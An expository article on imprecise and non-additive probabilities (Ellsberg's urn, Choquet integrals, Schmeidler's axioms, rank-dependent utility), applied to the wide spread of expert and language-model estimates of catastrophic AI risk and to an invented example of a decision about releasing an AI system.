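# Decision-making with imprecise or non-additive probabilities about catastrophic AI risk

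## Expected utility, ambiguity and the spread of AI risk estimates

Imprecise and non-additive probabilities represent uncertainty when the evidence is too thin to fix one probability for each event. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed them as alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which requires a single probability for each event. Some give each event a weight, and the weights do not have to add up the way probabilities do. Others separate the evidence for an event from the evidence against it, and still others use a set of probabilities.

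Catastrophic AI risk is an obvious case for trying imprecise or non-additive probabilities. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no frequencies to count, and informed people give estimates that differ by factors of hundreds. Their definitions of "catastrophe" also range from a million deaths to human extinction. Developers and governments still have to decide which systems to release and under what restrictions, and they can apply expected utility theory to those decisions only after someone has supplied a probability.

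### Probability, utility and the sure-thing principle

Decision theorists call each way the world might turn out a state, and they call a set of states an event. The event "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains then. A probability assigns every event a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the event that contains all the states. It is also additive, which means that when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. For example, if a machine has a 0.1 chance of a minor fault and a 0.005 chance of a serious one, and cannot have both, its chance of some fault is 0.105.

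Additivity requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1, which matters a great deal when evidence is scarce. Someone who lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 0.05 to 0.01 must therefore raise the probability of no catastrophe from 0.95 to 0.99, even if they have only learned that one argument for catastrophe was bad.

An option, or act, leads to some outcome in each state. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it:

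EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

An act with a 0.9 chance of utility 10 and a 0.1 chance of utility −10 has an expected utility of 9 − 1 = 8. Under expected utility theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility.

Expected utility theory is easy to apply to dice, where the probabilities are known. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to choices where the probabilities aren't given. He laid down axioms for preferences among acts and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as though maximising expected utility with a single subjective probability distribution. Van Oosten and Wang note in *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) that this result is attractive because it grounds probability in behaviour, since an observer can work out a person's probabilities from the bets the person prefers.

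One of Savage's axioms is the sure-thing principle. If two acts give the same outcome as each other whenever some event E occurs, the principle requires that a preference between them depend only on what they do when E does not occur. Replacing the shared outcome with a different shared outcome must therefore leave the preference unchanged. This is because the choice between the acts makes no difference if E occurs, so nothing about E can be a reason for picking one over the other.

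### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a set of bets in which many people break this rule and see nothing wrong with doing so. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody discloses. Somebody will draw one ball. The chooser first picks between bets A and B, then between bets C and D, with these prizes in dollars:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
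|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People usually choose A over B and D over C. Both chosen bets have a known number of winning balls, 30 for A and 60 for D. The number could be anything from 0 to 60 for B and from 30 to 90 for C.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let u be the utility of 100 dollars, with 0 for winning nothing. Preferring A to B requires r × u > b × u, so r > b. Preferring D to C requires (b + y) × u > (r + y) × u. The y cancels, which leaves b > r. The contradiction depends on additivity, which makes yellow contribute the same y to both sides. It does not depend on how much the chooser values money, as long as the chooser prefers 100 dollars to nothing, or on the fact that a third of the balls are red.

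The same choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing on yellow. C and D are the same two bets except that both pay 100 dollars on yellow, and this shared change should not affect the preference.

Defenders of Savage regard the usual choices as a mistake. They argue that nothing favours black over yellow, so a sensible person gives each colour a probability of one third and is indifferent in both choices. Critics reply that adding the yellow prize turns the unknown chance of winning a bet on black into a known two thirds, and the known one-third chance of winning a bet on red into an unknown one. Anyone who cares whether the odds are known therefore has a reason to consider the yellow prize, but the principle rules out considering it. The two sides dispute whether that reason is a good one. Van Oosten and Wang draw only the milder conclusion that the principle can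 fail to describe plausible behaviour when people know more about some events than about others.

### Risk, ambiguity and risk aversion

A bet on red involves risk because the chooser knows the probabilities, while a bet on black involves ambiguity because the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for acts with known outcome probabilities over otherwise similar acts with unknown ones.

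Risk aversion is distinct from ambiguity aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout, even when every probability is known. Expected utility theory represents this preference with a utility function that flattens as the sums grow, such as the square root.

Van Oosten and Wang give a variant of the urn that separates attitudes to ambiguity from attitudes to risk. Blue balls replace the black ones. A bet on blue pays 6 dollars, a bet on yellow pays 5, a bet on red pays 4, and a last option pays 1 dollar for certain. An ambiguity-averse person might treat the chance of blue as 0.25 and the chance of yellow as 0.28, although the two colours together make up two thirds of the urn. If this person's utility is linear in money, the ranking is blue (1.50), yellow (1.40), red (1.33), sure dollar (1.00). With square-root utility, the order reverses to sure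 dollar (1.00), red (0.67), yellow (0.63), blue (0.61). The attitude to ambiguity is the same in both rankings, so risk aversion alone produces the reversal.

If we keep the square root but remove the ambiguity by telling the person that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, the sure dollar still ranks first, but red falls from second place to last. Red had ranked second because its odds were known.

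A demand for caution about AI can rest on how bad a catastrophe would be or on aversion to ambiguity. An ordinary expected utility calculation already accounts for the badness by assigning catastrophe a very low utility. Aversion to ambiguity would be a further reason for caution, and it needs its own defence. AI risk involves a lot of ambiguity. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, holds that ignorance, rather than randomness, is the dominant form of uncertainty about AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes supplementing probability with separate measures of the evidence for and against.

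### How far the estimates diverge

The most widely used figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey asked some of them how probable it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way, without setting a deadline. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the same data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

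Grace and colleagues asked other respondents slightly different questions. When the question specified that extinction or disempowerment would come about through human inability to control advanced AI, 661 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. When it kept the general wording but added "within the next 100 years", 655 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction through AI advances in general, yet respondents gave it higher estimates. Nobody saw more than one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers do not look like estimates of a single underlying probability.

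How much weight to put on this is open to argument. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, takes the similar answers to four wordings of the question as a sign that the result is robust, according to its *FAQ*. But Grace and colleagues report an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. People who first saw example odds for other rare events gave far lower estimates. The AI researchers may be less suggestible, but only 15% of those contacted took part, and they are experts in building AI, with no known special skill at forecasting.

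Forecasters with such a skill also disagree. Lohn cites a median probability of 0.0038 for extinction caused by AI by 2100 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Lohn also discusses a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together AI risk "skeptics" and a "concerned" group. The skeptics gave a probability of 0.001 and the concerned group gave 0.25, which is 250 times as high. (Lohn describes the event in one place as existential catastrophe and in another as extinction by 2100, which are not quite the same.) The groups had different ideas of what counts as evidence. Members of the concerned group pointed to more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and they were readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly and doubted the value of long chains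 of reasoning.

This makes it hard to treat the estimates as noisy measurements of a common value. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 experts, also suggests this. The answers fell into two clusters of correlated beliefs. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and those in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group tended to know less of the AI safety literature. This doesn't show that reading it would change their minds, since people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and many of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. But if there are two clusters, the average of all the answers may be a number that hardly anyone holds. The public estimates that Field quotes from prominent computer scientists range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman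 Yampolskiy).

The 2023 survey is old for this field, and newer studies mostly cover other questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts answered over three rounds. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 in a business-as-usual scenario. Either a loss of over $100 billion or a million deaths counts as catastrophic in that study, so the result is compatible with almost any view about extinction. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could favour that policy whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

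*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists high estimates from three individual researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These estimates are for different events, so they are not directly comparable. They also come from people who chose to speak publicly, and that kind of self-selection can change a result substantially. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the 2023 question was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording had changed slightly and two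 years had passed, but the obvious difference is that the respondents were people who had chosen to attend the event.

Large language models' estimates vary much less than human researchers' estimates. In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% interval around it and a likely cause. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers. Newer models' estimates varied less than older models' and were no higher, but their intervals had higher upper bounds and nearly the same lower bounds.

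The agreement among the 241 models on roughly 10% is mostly evidence about what people have written. Suppose that each model's answer is the right answer plus an error shared by all the models and an error of its own. With a standard deviation of 4.6 points, averaging the 241 answers reduces the contribution of the individual errors to about 0.3 points but leaves the shared error unchanged. The spread between the models can't be used to estimate the shared error, because an error common to every answer creates no spread. There is good reason to expect a large shared error here, since developers train their models on overlapping text, which probably includes the published results of this very survey, and use similar methods to shape how models answer. In 18% of the explanations that Kauk collected, the model referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters.

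Two of Kauk's findings fit the echo explanation less well. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive, and price is a rough proxy for capability. Upper bounds were also 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning effort than at medium effort, while the estimates barely changed. These findings suggest that the models are not simply repeating one memorised figure, but they don't show that the more capable models' estimates are better informed.

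Some critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, conclude from this spread that the estimates are too unreliable to inform policy, but someone still has to decide what to do with the next AI system.

### The release example

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI system and can release it to everyone, restrict it to a small group of vetted users, or hold it back. Three states describe what would happen if people could use the system: no failure, an ordinary failure that does damage but allows recovery, and a catastrophe. The utilities and all other numbers in this example are invented.

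| Act | No failure | Ordinary failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −10 | −1000 |
| Restrict | 4 | −4 | −100 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the system gives up some of the benefit and limits the damage. Holding it back scores zero throughout, which assumes that no rival releases something similar. Ordinary failure has a known probability of 0.1, since failures of that sort are common enough to count. The probability of catastrophe, c, lies somewhere between 0.001 and 0.05, with a best guess of 0.005. That leaves 0.9 − c for no failure. (The survey figures above concern AI as a whole, often over an unlimited future, so nobody should read c as an estimate taken from them.)

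The expected utility of release is 10 × (0.9 − c) − 10 × 0.1 − 1000 × c, which simplifies to 8 − 1010c. The same steps give 3.2 − 104c for restrict and 0 for hold.

| c | Release | Restrict | Hold | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.99 | 3.10 | 0 | Release |
| 0.005 (best guess) | 2.95 | 2.68 | 0 | Release |
| 0.01 | −2.10 | 2.16 | 0 | Restrict |
| 0.05 | −42.50 | −2.00 | 0 | Hold |

At the best guess, release is narrowly the best act. Restrict overtakes it once c exceeds about 0.0053, only 0.0003 above the best guess, and hold becomes best above about 0.0308. Each of the three acts is therefore optimal for some value of c consistent with the evidence. Release's lead over restrict is much less sensitive to the probability of ordinary failure. One extra percentage point of ordinary failure reduces the lead by 0.12, while one extra percentage point of catastrophe reduces it by 9.06,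 about 75 times as much.

Under expected utility theory, a developer who is unsure about c should use its mean, because the expected utilities are linear in c. If 0.001 and 0.05 seem equally likely to be the true value, the mean is 0.0255 and restrict is best, with an expected utility of 0.55. Using the researchers' mean of 16.2% would lead to a very different calculation from using their median of 5%, and the theory requires the mean.

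Averaging hides how firm the resulting number is. Suppose one developer knows from a long record of similar systems that c is 0.005. Another thinks c is about 92% likely to be 0.001 and about 8% likely to be 0.05, which also averages to 0.005. Under expected utility theory, both should release, by the same margin of 0.27.

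## Non-additive weights and the Choquet integral

Expected utility theory treats these two developers alike because each has a 0.005 probability of catastrophe and, by additivity, a 0.995 probability of no catastrophe. Without additivity, their weights can differ. The developer with the long record can keep 0.005 and 0.995, while the other can have a small weight on catastrophe and a weight well below 0.995 on no catastrophe.

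### Capacities

A capacity is a function v that gives each event a weight from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the event that contains every state gets 1, and enlarging an event never lowers its weight. A probability distribution is a capacity that is also additive, which means that when two events cannot both happen, the weight of one or the other happening is the sum of their weights. With other capacities, that weight can be more or less than the sum. Gustave Choquet introduced capacities in the 1950s.

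In the release example, a cautious developer might use each event's lower probability as its capacity. The lower probability is the smallest probability the event can have when c is between 0.001 and 0.05.

| Event | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.001 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.1 |
| No failure | 0.85 |
| Ordinary failure or catastrophe | 0.101 |
| No failure or catastrophe | 0.9 |
| No failure or ordinary failure | 0.95 |

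Ordinary failure and its absence have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which sum to 1 because the developer knows the probability of ordinary failure. Catastrophe and its absence have weights of 0.001 and 0.95, which sum to 0.951. The missing 0.049 is the width of the range for c.

### From weights to a score

Multiplying the utility in each state by that state's weight and adding up the results gives the wrong score for an act, because the weights of the three states sum to only 0.951. An act worth 10 in every state would score 9.51, although the developer is certain to get 10. Grouping equal outcomes before weighting them would give the correct score of 10, but slightly improving the outcomes in two of the states would then split the group and lower the score to about 9.51.

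The Choquet integral avoids this by working with steps. Rank the act's outcomes from worst to best and start from the worst utility, which the developer gets whatever happens. Then go up the ranking. At each step, multiply the increase in utility by the capacity of the event that the act does at least that well, and add the result. With utilities u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ, the score is

u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × v(at least u₂) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × v(at least uₙ)

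Release has a worst utility of −1000. The step from −1000 to −10 adds 990, which the developer gets unless there is a catastrophe, so its weight is 0.95. The step from −10 to 10 adds 20 and requires that nothing fail, so its weight is 0.85. Release therefore scores −1000 + 990 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.85 = −42.5. Restrict scores −100 + 96 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.85 = −2, and hold scores 0. Hold is now the top-ranked act, whereas release ranked first at the best guess.

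When the capacity is additive, the formula is ordinary expectation with its terms rearranged. For example, the terms that contain u₂ combine to give it the multiplier v(at least u₂) − v(at least u₃), which for an additive v is the probability of getting exactly u₂. With c known to be 0.005, release scores −1000 + 990 × 0.995 + 20 × 0.895 = 2.95, the same as before.

Some acts depend only on whether an ordinary failure occurs. An act worth −10 if one occurs and 10 otherwise scores −10 + 20 × 0.9 = 8, which is also its expected utility at every value of c. Any model that departs from expected utility only where probabilities are unknown will also give 8. The developer's caution therefore changes the choice between release and hold but has no effect on choices that depend only on ordinary failure.

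### Ellsberg's choices

The Choquet integral also fits the choices that people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. Barnett and Ding (2024), in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, give red a weight of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3, as the known numbers of balls require. Black and yellow get only 1/6 each, and "red or black" and "red or yellow" get 1/2 each. If utility equals dollars, the bets score as follows:

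| Bet | Wins 100 dollars on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 33.33 |
| B | Black | 16.67 |
| C | Red or yellow | 50 |
| D | Black or yellow | 66.67 |

A beats B and D beats C, which no additive probabilities allow, because yellow would have to add the same amount to red as to black. Here, adding yellow to red raises the weight by 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2, but adding yellow to black raises it by 1/2, from 1/6 to 2/3, the known share of black and yellow together.

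### How an event's weight depends on the act

The decision weight of an outcome is the number that multiplies its utility in the Choquet integral. For release, the decision weights are 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for catastrophe, 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.1 for ordinary failure and 0.85 for no failure. Decision weights always sum to 1, even when the capacities of the separate states do not.

Suppose someone offers the developer a contract that pays 1000 units of utility in a catastrophe and nothing otherwise. Catastrophe is now the best state, its decision weight is 0.001, and the contract scores 1. The opposite contract, under which the developer loses 1000 in a catastrophe, scores −50. The developer would give up at most 1 to receive the first contract and would want at least 50 to accept the second. At prices between 1 and 50, the developer prefers to take neither side. Barnett and Ding report that Barnett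 and two other economists had earlier used a similar gap to explain why people sometimes leave their holdings of monetary assets unchanged.

The three states have six possible rankings, but this capacity produces only two sets of decision weights. Catastrophe has a weight of 0.05 whenever it is worse than no failure and 0.001 whenever it is better. Ordinary failure always has a weight of 0.1, and no failure has the remaining weight.

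Defenders of the model can rightly say that the capacity stays the same from act to act and only the multipliers derived from it change, so the developer need not believe that catastrophe becomes likelier whenever it would hurt. But the capacity is not purely a belief either. The weight of 1/6 on black could come from someone who thinks there are at least 15 black balls and at least 15 yellow ones, and who always assumes the worst. It could also come from someone who thinks there are anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, and who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case and one quarter on the best. These two people have different beliefs and different attitudes, but they would make the same choices in every bet on the urn.

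### Schmeidler's axioms

In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), the economist David Schmeidler gave capacities the kind of foundation that Savage had given to probabilities. The paper considers acts whose outcome in each state may be a lottery with known probabilities, which makes it possible to mix acts. In every state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives the outcome of f with probability α and the outcome of h with probability 1 − α.

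Four of Schmeidler's five axioms are standard. The chooser can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. Preferences are continuous, so sufficiently small changes in a mixture do not reverse a strict preference. They are also monotonic, so an act whose outcome is at least as good as another's in every state is at least as good overall. The chooser also strictly prefers at least one act to another.

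The fifth axiom replaces the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never changes which of them is better. Schmeidler requires this only of comonotonic acts. Two acts f and g are comonotonic if there are no states s and t such that f(s) ≻ f(t) and g(t) ≻ g(s), where ≻ means "is better than". In other words, they never rank two states in opposite ways. Comonotonic independence then requires that, if every two of the acts f, g and h are comonotonic and α lies strictly between 0 and 1,

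f ≻ g implies αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h

Schmeidler proved that someone who satisfies all five axioms chooses as if maximising a Choquet integral of utility. The capacity is unique, and so is the utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. In 1987 Itzhak Gilboa published a Savage-style counterpart that does not require lotteries with known probabilities.

The weaker axiom matters in Ellsberg's urn. An equal mixture of bet A and a bet on yellow gives a half chance of the prize if the ball is red or yellow, which amounts to half of bet C. Mixing bet B with the bet on yellow likewise gives half of bet D. Full independence would require anyone who prefers A to B to prefer the first mixture, but people who make the usual choices prefer the second. Comonotonic independence permits this because A does better on red than on black and B does the reverse.

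In Savage's setting, the corresponding axiom is the comonotonic sure-thing principle. It requires that replacing a shared outcome leave a preference unchanged so long as all the acts involved, before and after the replacement, are comonotonic. The chooser gives up the rest of the sure-thing principle, which covers acts whose outcomes order the states in opposite ways. Under both release and restrict, no failure is the best state and catastrophe the worst. A developer who compares only acts with that ranking is therefore an ordinary expected utility maximiser with c set at 0.05, and an observer who saw only those choices would see no departure from expected utility.

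### Convexity and the core

A capacity is convex, or supermodular, if for all events A and B

v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(A or B) + v(A and B)

For events that cannot both happen, this means that their union weighs at least as much as the sum of their separate weights. More generally, a state adds at least as much weight to a large event as to a smaller event inside it. In the urn, yellow adds 1/6 on its own and 1/2 when joined to black. The urn capacity and the release capacity are both convex.

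The core of a capacity is the set of probability distributions that give every event a probability at least as large as its capacity. In the release example, the core is the set of distributions in which ordinary failure has probability 0.1 and c is between 0.001 and 0.05, which is the credal set that the capacity came from. In the urn example, it is the set of distributions in which red has probability 1/3 and black has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2 (equivalent to 15 to 45 black balls).

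If the capacity is convex, an act's Choquet integral equals its lowest expected utility over the core. Choosing by the Choquet integral is then the same as choosing by maxmin, the rule that picks the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. The expected utility of release, 8 − 1010c, reaches its lowest value of −42.5 at c = 0.05.

Half of the proof works for any capacity. An expected utility can also be calculated in steps, by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each increase in utility multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Under every distribution in the core, each of these probabilities is at least as large as the corresponding capacity, so the expected utility can't be below the Choquet integral.

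The other half uses convexity to find a distribution in the core whose expectation equals the Choquet integral. The act's decision weights, treated as probabilities, give this expectation, so we only need to show that they belong to the core. We can build any event A by adding its states one at a time, from the one where the act does best to the one where it does worst. Each state's decision weight is the capacity it adds to the event made up of all the better states. The part of A built so far lies inside that event, so by convexity, adding the state to that part raises its capacity by at most the state's decision weight. The capacity of A therefore cannot exceed the sum of its states' decision weights, which is the condition for being in the core.

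Lower probabilities do not always form a convex capacity. Suppose two fair coins are linked so that they either always match or always differ, but we don't know which. "First coin heads" and "second coin heads" each have a lower probability of 1/2. "At least one head" also has a lower probability of 1/2, in case the coins match, and "both heads" has a lower probability of 0, in case they differ. Convexity would require 1/2 + 1/2 ≤ 1/2 + 0, which is false. An act worth 1 for each head has an expected utility of 1 whichever way the coins are linked, but its Choquet integral is 1/2, because the calculation takes the probability of at least one head from the matching case and the probability of both heads from the differing case. So when a credal set is more complicated than the one in the release example, turning it into a capacity can add pessimism that the set does not justify.

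In Schmeidler's setting, the capacity is convex exactly when the decision-maker is uncertainty averse. Schmeidler defined uncertainty aversion as a preference for mixing, meaning that when two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each score 16.67. An equal mixture of them gives a half chance of the prize if either colour is drawn, so it has a known one-third chance of winning and scores 50 × 2/3 = 33.33.

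### Hedging

*Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) describes comonotonic acts as those that order the states in the same way from best to worst. Such acts cannot hedge one another, because neither improves in the states where the other gets worse. The Choquet integral is additive for comonotonic acts. Release and restrict are comonotonic, so an act that added their utilities in each state would score −44.5, the sum of −42.5 and −2.

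When two acts rank the states in opposite ways, their separate scores may not add up to the score of the two combined. Suppose the developer can combine release with an emergency measure worth 1000 in a catastrophe and nothing otherwise. The package is worth 10 with no failure, −10 with an ordinary failure and 0 in a catastrophe. Ordinary failure is now the worst state, and the package's score is −10 + 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.85 = 7.5. Scored separately, release gets −42.5 and the measure gets 1, a total of −41.5.

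The difference of 49 arises because release is scored separately at c = 0.05 and the measure at c = 0.001, although c can have only one value. The package has an expected utility of 8 − 10c, which varies only between 7.5 and 7.99, so pessimism about c barely lowers its score. With a convex capacity, a package never scores below the sum of its parts' separate scores.

This makes the value of the measure depend on what the developer is already doing. It improves the score of releasing by 50 and the score of holding by 1. An expected utility maximiser with c = 0.005 would value it at 5 in both cases. Without the measure, the cautious developer would hold. To have it and release, they would give up as much as 7.5, which is more than the 5 that the expected utility maximiser would give up.

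One of the main disputes about the model is whether this is a virtue. Someone who accepts the sure-thing principle will object that the measure does the same thing in the same circumstances whatever else the developer does. (The example assumes that people outside the developer's control could use the system anyway, or that the chance of a catastrophe is otherwise the same in both cases.) Defenders of the model reply that the measure removes exposure to an unknown number when the developer releases, and creates such exposure when the developer holds. Both sides can agree that in practice, anyone who uses the model has to score whole plans. A company that had one team evaluate releases and another evaluate safety measures, and then added up the results, would reject a package that it should accept under its own capacity.

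### Distorting known probabilities

Decision weights can differ from probabilities even when there is no ambiguity. In 1953 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which every probability is known. The first is between a certain million dollars and a gamble with a 0.10 chance of five million, a 0.89 chance of one million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The second is between a 0.11 chance of one million and a 0.10 chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second, but no utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × U(one million) to exceed 0.10 × U(five million), and the second requires the opposite.

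John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, published in 1982, allows both choices. It replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as some outcome with a distorted value g(p), where g rises from 0 to 1, and adds up the steps as before. This is a Choquet integral with the capacity g(P(A)). Suppose g(p) = p² and the utilities of winning nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2. The certain million scores 1 and beats the gamble, which scores 0.9901. In the second choice, the chance of five million scores 0.02 and beats the chance of one million, which scores 0.0121.

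Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, extends this idea by taking one Choquet integral for gains and another for losses. According to Barnett and Ding's summary, it fits people's tendency to avoid risk when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, and to seek it when gains are unlikely or losses are likely. These theories mainly describe behaviour. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula as rank-dependent utility, but Buchak defends it as an account of rational choice, arguing that a reasonable person may give an act's bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does.

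Distorting a single probability distribution cannot explain Ellsberg's choices, because g never reverses the order of two probabilities, so the contradiction remains. A general capacity can explain them because it can give different weights to two equally probable events when one of them is ambiguous. However, it has many free parameters. With ten states, a general capacity requires 1,022 values, compared with nine probabilities and one function g for a distorted distribution.

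Two 2025 papers give separate sets of axioms for a model that combines a capacity with a distortion, an approach Tversky and Craig Fox introduced in 1995. Buchak, in *A unified treatment of risk and ambiguity within a rank-dependent framework* (2025), starts with "as-if" probabilities that are additive for unambiguous events and non-additive for ambiguous ones, then distorts them according to the chooser's attitude to risk. Van Oosten and Wang, in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025), reach the same form from different assumptions. They assume a supply of events with known probabilities, such as the spins of a roulette wheel, and use these events as a measuring device.

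The matching probability of an event A is the known probability of winning a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if A happens. If you are indifferent between a bet on black and a 1/6 chance of the same prize, your matching probability for black is 1/6. Van Oosten and Wang prove that under their axioms the matching probabilities form a unique capacity ν, and that the person maximises the Choquet integral of utility with respect to the capacity g(ν(A)). The function ν captures the effect of ambiguity on the choice, and g captures how the person weights known probabilities.

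The release example shows how different the two effects are. The table uses g(p) = p² for any distortion and the lower probabilities for any capacity. The last column is for the act whose outcome depends only on ordinary failure.

| Model | Weight of catastrophe in release | Release | Restrict | Hold | Ordinary-failure act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, c = 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.95 | 2.68 | 0 | 8 |
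| Distortion only, c = 0.005 | 0.010 | −3.85 | 1.45 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Capacity only | 0.05 | −42.5 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| Capacity and distortion | 0.098 | −92.08 | −7.58 | 0 | 6.2 |

The distortion roughly doubles the weight of catastrophe and nearly doubles the weight of ordinary failure, from 0.1 to 0.19 in the last column. The capacity multiplies the weight of catastrophe by ten without changing the weight of ordinary failure. A developer who wants to be more careful about catastrophes without becoming more careful about everything therefore has a reason to appeal to ambiguity rather than to a general dislike of risk.

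It can be hard to tell ambiguity aversion from risk aversion by observing behaviour. Van Oosten and Wang describe one person who judges acts by their average payoff but doubts the reference distribution, and so also considers other distributions, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. A second person fully trusts the reference distribution but is risk-averse, with an exponential utility function. With suitable parameters, the two rank all acts the same way. To tell them apart, we would need to see them choose among bets on events whose probabilities both accept as known, since the first person would be neutral towards those risks. Van Oosten and Wang also construct a person who likes to hedge everywhere but is not ambiguity-averse, so a taste for hedging does not prove ambiguity aversion.

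Van Oosten and Wang show that the model has a second form if the person also ignores any difference between two acts that has zero probability under a reference distribution. In this form, the person uses that one distribution for every act but distorts it differently for different acts. For example, an investor may estimate that an old share and a new cryptocurrency have the same distribution of losses and still prefer the share, because they distort the estimate for the cryptocurrency more pessimistically.

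### What experiments show about event weights

Matching probabilities let researchers measure event weights without first measuring utility. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, did this for movements of the Amsterdam stock index over about 25 minutes, using the choices of 99 students. They divided the possible movements into three events and measured the matching probability of each event and each pair. For an ambiguity-neutral person, the difference between the average for the pairs and the average for the single events is 1/3, whatever the person believes about the index. The students' difference fell about 15% short of this without time pressure and 34% short with it, which means they distinguished too little between likely and unlikely events. They showed no general aversion to ambiguity. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, in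 *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, found the same insensitivity to likelihood outside the laboratory, but they also found ambiguity aversion.

Baillon and colleagues caution that their measures work less well for very unlikely events, the case that matters for catastrophes. *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) describes an experiment designed for such events. A bag held an undisclosed number of tickets marked with undisclosed numbers between 1 and 200. Each of 99 students picked six numbers, then compared bets on one to six of them with bets at known probabilities. They did the same for bets on the opposite events. About half the students could win 300 euros, while the others received 300 euros at the start and could lose it. Each student had a small chance of playing one choice for real.

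Under ambiguity neutrality, the weight of one number plus the weight of three others equals the weight of all four. The students' weights for the two parts summed to more than their weight for all four. Across three such comparisons, the median excess was 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points for gains and 0.75 to 0.95 points for losses. These excesses are large for such rare events, because a neutral person who thought all the numbers equally likely would give a single number a weight of 0.5%. About a third of the students were close to neutral on all the measures, and roughly a tenth overweighted the rare events very heavily. The weights of an event and its opposite usually summed to about 1, so there was again little general ambiguity aversion.

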